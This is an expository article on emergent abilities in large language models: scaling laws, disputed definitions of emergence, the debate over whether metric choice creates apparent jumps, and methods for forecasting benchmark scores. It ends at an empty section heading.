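# Emergent abilities and non-linear behaviour in large language models

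## What emergence means and why it is disputed

In research on large language models, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Most people who use the term also mean that the ability appears abruptly, at a size nobody could have predicted. The term spread after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which a family of models scored no better than chance at several sizes and then did well at a larger one, often only the largest. Some critics soon attributed the jumps to the way researchers score tests. Others objected to the word itself, which already had a stricter meaning in the study of complex systems.

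### Training, scale and loss

Developers make a language model by training a neural network to predict text. The network takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that start out random. The training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its explainer on emergence that nobody enters facts or grammar by hand. The finished network's parameters still look random, and its developers find out what it can do by testing it. The term "language model" has since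 broadened, and the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for networks that handle images, code and commands to software tools. The cases that started the dispute over emergence all involve text.

Scale means the size of a training run, measured by the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the run takes. Compute depends on the other two measures. Figures listed by Wei and colleagues show that GPT-3, the model family OpenAI presented in 2020, took about six operations per parameter per training token. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) FLOPs, a little over 3 × 10²³. The smallest has 125 million parameters and trained on the same amount of text,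 using about 1,400 times less compute. Across model families, fewer parameters don't always mean less compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its Gopher but used about as much compute because it trained on far more text.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a stretch of unseen text with T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

that is, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, one at a tenth adds 2.30, and one that it predicted with certainty adds nothing. The same quantity goes by the names of cross-entropy and log-perplexity.

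This loss falls in a regular pattern as models grow. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe how the loss follows an almost exactly straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes against compute, data or parameters. A straight line on such axes is a power law, L ≈ a · C⁻ᵇ, so each tenfold increase in compute C multiplies the loss L by the same factor. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. They hold only if the developer increases parameters, data and training together, since a shortage of one limits the gain from the rest, and the loss can never reach zero because some of the variation in text is unpredictable. Within those limits, the laws are accurate enough for a developer to fit the line on small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying to train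 it.

### From loss to test scores

Researchers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, popularised few-shot prompting. In this method, the tester writes some solved examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, then adds an unsolved one and lets the model continue the text. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. None of these methods changes the model's parameters.

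The number of examples in the prompt makes a large difference. The biggest GPT-3 solved 34.2% of three-digit additions with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with fifty. Benchmark scores therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a finding that models below a certain size cannot do a task may not hold with a different prompt.

As models grow, scores on some tasks follow a different pattern from the loss. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the few-shot scores of the eight GPT-3 models that Brown and colleagues trained rise steadily, from smallest to largest, through 7, 16, 27, 32, 42, 52, 58 and 71%. On three-digit addition, the same models score 0.15, 0.45, 0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90, 8.4 and 80.4%. When given a word spelled backwards and asked for the original, all eight score below 0.5%. The loss curve cannot be used to predict which of these patterns a task will follow.

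A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even when its performance on individual tasks jumps, because each task makes up a tiny share of what the model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where single days are much harder to forecast than seasonal averages. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to the answer of a sum, and that the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0 between two model sizes. The overall loss then falls by 0.000005, which is too little to notice on the curve. This explains why abrupt tasks and a smooth loss are compatible, but not why performance on a given task changes abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues write that it is not clear when or why this happens.

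### The cases that Wei and colleagues collected

Wei and colleagues grouped scattered observations of this sort into a category. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As they describe it, performance stays near the level of random guessing as scale increases, then rises well above that level past some threshold. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

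Three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 is the best-known case of emergence. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" puts the threshold at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter version. On a related benchmark of addition, subtraction and multiplication, Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOPs. Only the full-size GPT-3, trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, had any real success with four- or five-digit sums.

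MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects from mathematics to law, has four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with around 10²² FLOPs or less do no better than guessing on average. Ganguli and colleagues report that the small Gopher models all score under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model reaches 60%.

The Word in Context test (WiC) asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, none of which helped, and suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two snippets of text. They considered its design a possible cause and suggested training a large model that reads in both directions. Google then scaled up PaLM, a model of the same basic type as GPT-3, and the version with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs beat chance without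 any such redesign. Wei and colleagues take this as a caution that a flat curve at today's largest size is weak evidence of a permanent limit. However, BERT-Large, a much smaller model that researchers had trained specifically on WiC, already scored 69.6% when GPT-3 was failing. Neural networks could therefore already do the task, and the ability that appeared in PaLM was doing it from a prompt.

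Wei and colleagues also count the benefit of a prompting or further training method as emergent if the method helps large models but does nothing for small ones or harms them. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only from around 10²³ FLOPs. Training on written instructions hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at around 100 billion. The scale required is not always large, however. Fine-tuning a model to write its working on a "scratchpad" helped with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters up, which was already tiny by 2022.

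Deciding which tasks count as emergent took judgement. Wei and colleagues hand-sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a suite of tests contributed by many research groups, into smoothly improving, emergent and flat. About 40 tasks fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions to give a steady score. The two co-authors who did the sorting acknowledged that "near-random" has no fixed boundary, so they labelled a task emergent only if both were confident. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Mathematics and arithmetic, the source of the earliest examples, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

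The thresholds reported in 2022 are also specific to the models and prompts of the time. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not, perhaps because of better training data. The threshold for arithmetic has since fallen much further. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports the accuracy of several open models on simple addition problems before any tuning for instructions or arithmetic: 100% for LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, 99% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion, and 98.5% for Gemma 2 with 9 billion. A GPT-3 model of comparable size solved fewer than 1% of three-digit addition problems, although the problem sets differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

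Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection. They warned that exact match, a score that gives credit only when the whole answer is right, can hide gradual progress, and they checked six emergent BIG-Bench tasks for this. In all six, the loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary score had not yet risen. They still called the abilities emergent because scores with partial credit also jumped on the tasks they tried, several of their cases were multiple-choice tests with no long answer to match, and they could not predict from the improving loss where the jump would come.

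### Competing definitions

Much of the later argument is between people who use "emergence" to mean different things. The modern usage goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that one cannot understand large aggregates of particles through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles" (quoted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*). In his view, new properties appear at each level of complexity and need research of their own. He does not require these properties to appear suddenly.

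Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, defines emergence as qualitative change that arises from quantitative increases in scale. Wei's team adapted their general definition from his blog post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022). He does not require the change to be sudden, and reserves "phase transition" for cases where it is. Uranium is a sudden case, because a chain reaction starts only above a critical mass. Division of labour develops gradually as a population grows, but Steinhardt still counts it as emergence. On this view, showing emergence means showing that the large system does something different in kind, however steeply the curve rises.

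Wei and colleagues gave a tighter definition. Their description of the graph includes a sharp rise, and they use "phase transition" for the whole category. But as CSET points out, their one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, and taken literally it is very broad. Professional basketball players, for example, can do things on court that they could not do at the age of five, because of many small improvements. That would count as emergence under the short definition, but not under the rest of the paper. Anyone who cites the 2022 definition should therefore say whether they mean only that an ability is present in large models and absent in smaller ones, or also that its rise was sharp and unforeseen. Evidence that the ability grew smoothly refutes only the second version.

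The philosopher Mark Bedau, whom CSET quotes, takes a much more permissive view and regards emergence as "the rule rather than the exception". On this view, ant colonies, markets and bureaucracies all have it. CSET applies the idea to deep learning. Engineers design only the network's structure and the training algorithm, so everything a trained model can do is emergent, including both answering TriviaQA questions and adding three-digit numbers. Steinhardt similarly argues in *Appendix: More Is Different in Other Domains* that emergence is so common in the sciences, especially biology, that people should expect it in machine learning by default. This usage is defensible and has a long history, but it doesn't distinguish gradual improvement from sudden jumps, so it doesn't help predict whether the next model will bring a surprise. Some papers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained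 the model for it, a related definition with the same drawback.

At the other extreme stand Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, who approach the matter from the science of complex systems. For them a system shows emergence when it reorganises in such a way that a new and simpler description is enough to predict it. Engineers can calculate how water flows through a pipe from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without following a single molecule. The simpler description "screens off" the details below it: once you have it, knowing the details adds little. That, they argue, is what Anderson meant by "different", and the literature on language models has mostly lost it. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

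- adding components produces a new organisation that allows a more economical description;
- the system passes through a rapid change, like a phase transition, into such an organisation;
- the model forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them;
- it discovers a new set of basic elements, an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- abilities that come from one task carry over to others.

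Only the second involves sharpness, and even there it has to come with a new organisation. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that does nothing useful until somebody adds the last control loop, and then works perfectly. Its performance jumps, but no one would say that a new level of organisation had emerged. Emergence can also happen without a jump, as in the flow of a fluid. If they are right, an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Berti and colleagues take the same position in their survey.

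Krakauer and colleagues add a reason for being stricter with language models than with crystals or gases. In physics, complex behaviour arises from simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each parameter individually to fit a vast body of human text. If training copied a behaviour from that text, they see little reason to call it emergent. This conflicts with the permissive view held by CSET, which calls abilities emergent because training, not an engineer, produced them. Krakauer and colleagues treat training as a form of engineering and ask for evidence from inside the network before they will use the word.

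Such evidence is scarce. One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seems to have formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. They hesitate even about this case, because another study described the supposed board model as a large bag of heuristics, and the evidence that the network uses it to predict moves was weak. Berti and colleagues credit Wei's team with cataloguing 137 emergent abilities and say that most of these have not been tested against the internal standard.

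The strict definition is probably the best one for a scientist who wants to know what changed inside a network, and it guards against reading too much into a graph. However, Krakauer and colleagues admit that they have no theory of which tasks a model can master simply by growing and which need an internal reorganisation. An official therefore can't use the definition to predict whether next year's model will be able to break into computer systems, and would care about the break-ins whether or not the model's internal workings could then be described more simply.

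### One curve under each definition

The GPT-3 addition scores show how far the verdict depends on the definition. Brown and colleagues gave each model 2,000 problems with numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999, fifty solved examples in the prompt, and credit only for an exactly correct answer. These are the results for the six largest models, with the compute figures that Wei and colleagues list:

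| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Correct | Out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.30% | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.55% | 11 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.75% | 15 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.90% | 18 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8.4% | 168 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80.4% | 1,608 |

The literal definition requires an ability to be absent in small models and present in large ones. In the model with 6.7 billion parameters, the ability is very poor but not absent. The model was right 18 times in 2,000 tries, whereas always answering 999, the most common sum, would be right about twice. The ability does count as emergent if the analyst chooses a minimum accuracy for "present". With a minimum of 5%, it emerges in the 13-billion model, and with 50%, it emerges in the largest.

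The result also meets the criteria of sharpness and unpredictability, with one reservation. Over the first four models, the score gains about 0.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending a straight line through them to the size of the full GPT-3 gives a forecast of just under 2%. A power law, which allows for faster growth from a low base, gives about 5%. The actual score was 80%, so extrapolation from this score failed badly. The reservation is that the last two rows differ by a factor of almost 14 in compute, with no model in between, so the data don't show whether the score jumped at some point in that gap or climbed steadily across it.

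For Steinhardt, the change is emergent if it is a change in kind. It arguably is, since a tool that gets four sums in five right is a different sort of thing from one that almost always fails. The memorisation check supports this a little. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions, and wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, which looks like a botched calculation rather than a missing entry in a memorised table. The change is also emergent for Bedau, but so is any other curve, including the steady climb on TriviaQA.

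Krakauer and colleagues would not answer from six scores alone, because the scores don't show whether the largest model contains a compact procedure for addition that the smaller ones lack. They would want somebody to examine the largest model's internal workings for such a procedure.

### Why it matters for safety

Ganguli and colleagues saw a policy problem in the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. It is rational for developers to spend heavily on a larger model because they can calculate in advance how much the loss will improve, and they know that performance on most tasks improves with it. But they don't know which specific abilities the model will have, including harmful ones. Safety tests on a smaller version may therefore miss harmful abilities that appear only in the larger one. Even in a finished model, abilities can go unnoticed until someone types the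 right input. The makers of AI Dungeon, for example, had adapted GPT-3 solely for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it talk about anything they liked.

Ganguli and colleagues give harmless examples of abrupt change: sums, exam questions and short programs. One can reasonably infer that dangerous abilities will also arrive abruptly, since nothing about arithmetic suggests it should be special, but these examples don't show this directly. CSET illustrates the stakes with a model that, at some size, becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws. Weaker models would give developers and governments warning if this ability grew gradually, but if it came in one step, they would have no warning until a model already had it.

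CSET reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the 2022 findings as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", which overstates the criticism. The criticism showed that, for some tasks, a score that gives partial credit rises smoothly where an all-or-nothing score jumps. It did not show that anyone could have chosen the right partial-credit score before the jump. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters in practice, because a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful, or dangerous, than one that cannot do it at all.

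Researchers have offered four main explanations for the jumps. The first is that something really changes in the model at a certain scale. The second is that the scoring creates the appearance of a jump. Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues at Stanford argued this in 2023 after finding no jumps on 25 of 29 metrics, a count given in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. The third is that larger models are better at using the examples and instructions in a prompt, so the test begins to bring out an ability that was already there. The fourth is that models learn many small skills abruptly, each at its own scale, and the loss looks smooth only because it averages over all of them.

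## Choosing a score that does not create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute many of the published jumps to the choice of score. They consider only emergence that is sharp and unpredictable. They argue, in a few lines of algebra, that a model can improve steadily at a task while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

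### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Start with a loss per token that falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (c/N)ᵃ,

where c and a are positive constants. Since the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token,

p(N) = exp(−(c/N)ᵃ),

which climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and the test uses exact match. The model has to get every token right. If its errors on different tokens are independent, it does so with probability

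exact match ≈ pᴸ.

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving additions and deletions aside, the average is

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

For an answer of ten tokens, the formulas give these values:

| Probability p of a correct token | Loss per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer |
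|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the first row and the second, the model corrects three of its five wrong tokens, but exact match rises by only 11 points. Correcting the other two raises it by almost 90 points. Someone who sees only the exact-match column would think the model learned the task late and quickly.

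Longer answers delay the rise in score. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) puts the delay for an answer with k parts at a factor of k^(1/a) in scale. If a is one half, a ten-part answer needs 100 times the scale of a one-part answer to reach the same score. On the usual logarithmic axis, the curve for long answers has the same shape as the curve for a single token but sits further to the right. Miranda said in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that accuracy on a single token is already an exponential function of the loss, so it can rise sharply too. Longer answers move the steep part of the curve into the range of sizes that developers test, which leaves the small models on the flat part.

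Any score with a cut-off can have a similar effect. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get a little higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle changes abruptly. Suppose the jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 cm. An athlete who averages 90 cm clears the hurdle about 2% of the time, one who averages 100 cm clears it half the time, and one who averages 110 cm almost always clears it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the continuous score of a model at scale s as Zₛ, and the benchmark reports only the probability that Zₛ exceeds a threshold τ. Multiple-choice tests have such a cut-off because only the model's highest-ranked option counts.

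### Rescoring the published jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic, using the four sizes OpenAI sold access to at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples, then had it multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. When they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match, performance showed the familiar jump as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily. As the algebra predicted, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

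Because the outputs stayed the same, only the score can explain the difference between the two curves. The evidence that the new curve is smooth is weaker. The curve has four points, and the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, so a sizeable kink could go undetected.

Other families were closed to outsiders, so for the second test the team turned to published results on BIG-Bench. They borrowed a formula from the benchmark's makers that divides the total change in score across a model family by the typical step between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Applied to the GPT-3 scores quoted in the previous section, it gives about 6 for the steady climb on TriviaQA and about 320 for three-digit addition. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks prefer, at most 5 had any case that looked emergent by this formula. A high value is only a hint, so they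 also went through a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Those fell under 4 of the 39 metrics, and just two, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of them. (The count of 25 out of 29 that Stanford HAI gave comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

I would be wrong to lean on the 35 empty metrics too heavily.

 Several of them, such as a stereotype score for gender minorities, look specific to one or two tasks and had little chance of showing a jump. The follow-up on Google's LaMDA models is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grading and switched to the Brier score, which for a two-way outcome is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option. The jumps disappeared. They also warn that some published jumps may be flukes, since BIG-Bench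 offers about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families to search through. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced jumps in image models, where the researchers knew of no reported cases. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for some cut-offs. Networks that classify handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when success required getting every image in a group right. These experiments show that a score can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose that way.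 The paper states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Measuring below the floor

A small test makes the effect worse. At p = 0.5 in the table above, the model gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions. A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, which for a ten-token answer means any p up to 0.70. Because of this floor effect, a model that gets most tokens right can score the same as one that gets none right.

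One remedy is a larger test, but at one success in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a correct answer. Collecting ten correct answers takes about 10,000 questions, and the estimate is still uncertain by roughly a third. Token edit distance needs far fewer questions because each answer supplies ten observations instead of one. If errors are independent, the same 100 questions are enough to estimate a p of 0.5 to within about 3 percentage points.

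Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept exact match but sampled more answers to each question. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until r of them are correct and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. They set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after a fixed number of samples, typically 100,000. When r is small, r/K overestimates the success rate on average. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the estimate averages about 7 in 1,000. Waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

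If the loss on each token of the answer follows a power law with the same exponent, the success rate P obeys −ln P = cN⁻ᵃ, a straight line when one plots the logarithm of −ln P against the logarithm of N. Hu's team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and text. They fitted the line to the models up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the success rate of the largest:

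| Test | Actual | Forecast from one curve for the whole test | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code models | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code-and-text models | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline figure, a deviation of 0.05%, comes from the first row. The other per-question forecasts missed by 3%, 2% and 19%. Fitting each question separately usually helped because questions differ so much. Between the smallest model and the one with 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 80% on an easy HumanEval problem and from zero to 0.8% on a hard one. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a similar spread for the open Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics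 problems, with a long tail of problems that a model almost never solves in one attempt.

The result is real progress on Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent ability, because small models had scored only zeros on ordinary tests. But the forecast covers a short distance, since the target model has 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest and used about 2.5 times the compute. Its best score is also only 6%, so there was no jump to competence to forecast. PassUntil also needs tasks that a model cannot pass by guessing. Hu's team had to remove films with titles like "It", which a model can produce by chance.

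Some tasks did not follow the straight line even at this resolution. Hu and colleagues used eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, improvement sped up with model size, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. They prove that a chain of steps cannot cause accelerated emergence if each step follows its own power law, because the slowest step comes to dominate and progress slows down. They guess that several mechanisms inside the network compete and a faster-improving one takes over. They supported this guess only by fitting curves after the fact, and they did not forecast performance on these tasks.

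### Which objections hold

The algebra assumes that the loss on the answers falls smoothly. Scaling laws establish this for text in general, but the answers to one task are a tiny part of that text, so the assumption needs checking for each task. The six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues checked in 2022 fit the assumption well. The loss fell as the LaMDA models grew, even among those too small to beat chance, roughly those with up to 27 billion parameters.

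However, on the three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the model size where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points to the task of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss has a large kink that exact-match scoring cannot have caused. I think this is the best reply to Schaeffer's team, though it rests on very few tasks.

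*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples during training.

Partial credit alone doesn't make a score smooth, which weakens another of Wei and colleagues' replies. They found that scores with partial credit also jumped, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with reference texts. Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which both scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. BLEU multiplies together the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a three-word answer identical to the reference can score zero because it has no four-word run. The simulations leave out BLEURT, a third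 score that also jumped.

Critics also object that errors on different tokens are not independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede this in a footnote. If the tokens in an answer were always all right or all wrong, exact match would equal p whatever the answer's length. The formula can also mislead when p varies between questions. If a model has p = 0.99 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, the average is 0.745, from which the formula predicts 5% exact match on ten-token answers, but the model would score 45%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue from other teams' measurements that only 5 to 10% of tokens are hard decisions and that errors cluster around them. These objections make pᴸ a poor predictor of exact-match scores, but they weaken the explanation much less, because GPT-3's accuracy did fall roughly geometrically with the length of the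 answer.

Wei's main objection is that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule that gives 37 more credit than −2.591 would be arbitrary. Miranda answers that schools do give some marks for a sum with one forgotten carry. Wei is right about what the user wants, but this concerns which jumps matter, and Schaeffer's team could accept it without changing their explanation of what causes the jumps.

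Nobody used edit distance to forecast GPT-3's arithmetic; the smooth curve came after the jump. Some smooth metrics were already in use, since the Brier score dates from 1950 and BIG-Bench reported it. But a forecaster has to know which smooth score to watch and what level of it corresponds to success. Barak thinks this is often impossible for reasoning tasks, because we may not know how to break a task into simpler parts until a model has solved it. Wei and colleagues could see that the loss was falling but could not tell from it where the scores would rise.

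GPT-3's three-digit additions show how hard this can be. Under the formula, −ln of the exact-match score should fall as a power of model size. It falls from 5.8 at 760 million parameters to 4.7 at 6.7 billion, then to 2.5 at the next model, which is about twice as large. A power law fitted to the four models from 760 million to 6.7 billion parameters predicts a score of about 3% for the full GPT-3, which scored 80%. The sudden drop may partly reflect the mix of questions. About 1% of the sums have both numbers below 100, so the 0.9% that the 6.7-billion model got right could be mostly these easy ones, and its success rate on three-digit numbers could be far lower. Separate curves for easy and hard sums might be straighter, but the published average doesn't separate the two.

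Forecasts have improved since Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence for them. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used Pythia models trained with less compute to predict how often the one trained with the most would solve school mathematics problems. The forecasts became reliable once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, which is a wider gap than the one between GPT-3's two largest versions. The typical error was about 10% of −ln of the success rate, so if the true rate were 2%, the forecast would typically fall between about 1.4% and 3%. They also related success to the probability a model assigns to a worked reference solution. That relationship stayed stable even when they fitted it to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts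 were no more accurate overall. Applying it to a model that hasn't been trained yet would require forecasting that probability first.

Smooth scores can now predict some results, but not for tasks whose curves bend. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI in 2023 that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". His team's experiments don't support so broad a claim, because the team rescored jumps that were already known.

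## Multiple-choice tests and scores that fall before they rise

Several of the best-known jumps come from multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the model's whole answer can be a single letter. The need to get every token of a long answer right can't explain those jumps, because with one token pᴸ is just p. The scoring can still produce a jump, because a multiple-choice score depends on how the probability the model gives the right option compares with the probabilities it gives the wrong ones.

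### From the right option to the accuracy score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation one step at a time. It starts from ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct option out of everything it could write next. Undoing the logarithm gives p itself. The next step throws away everything except the listed options and rescales:

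share of the correct option = p(correct) / Σ p(option),

where the sum runs over all the listed options. Accuracy on the question is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

The team used five families of open models and twelve benchmarks, and calculated how closely each of these quantities followed training compute on each question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was ln p. Using p itself gives the same result, because the logarithm doesn't change the order of the models and rank correlation depends only on order. Dividing p by its total over the listed options cut the share to about 40%, and converting the result to accuracy lowered it further. The ordering was the same for most of the other benchmarks and model families.

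Part of that last drop occurs because accuracy on a single question can only be zero or one. If only the largest of the eight Pythia models gets a question right, accuracy never falls as the models grow, yet its rank correlation with size is only 0.58 because the other seven models are tied at zero. The share is continuous, so such ties don't explain the drop in its correlation, and most of the overall drop happens at that step.

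Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. If the correct option on a four-way question has a 0.4 share of the probability, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each but wrong when one of them has the whole remaining 0.6. A share above a half guarantees a correct answer and a share below a quarter rules one out, but in between the outcome depends on how the model divides the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together with compute, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close in probability to the right option.

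Here is an invented question with four options, put to three models of increasing size:

| Model | Right option | Best wrong option | Other two | Loss on right option | Share of right option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02, 0.02 | 3.00 | 33% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20, 0.18 | 1.61 | 25% | 0 |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.10 | 1.20 | 38% | 1 |

Between the small and medium models, the probability of the right option quadruples, but accuracy stays at 0. The right option's share of the probability assigned to all the options falls, because the wrong options also become much more probable. Between the medium and large models, the right option's probability grows less, but accuracy rises to 1. The Brier score, which for several options sums the squared errors in all the shares, goes from 0.64 to 0.75 to 0.54. Lower is better, so the medium model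 scores worse than the small one, and the large model scores best.

The answer to a single question always flips between wrong and right in one step. A benchmark's score jumps only if many of its questions flip at about the same scale; otherwise the steps average out into a slope. Learning the multiple-choice format, in which a letter stands for an option, could make many questions flip together.

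These results qualify the 2023 finding that switching to the Brier score removed the jumps on LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. In the later data, the Brier score did not restore the link with compute and was hardly better than the share it is calculated from. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Du and others on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, in which jumps on MMLU persisted under both the Brier score and the probability of the correct option.

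### What to record

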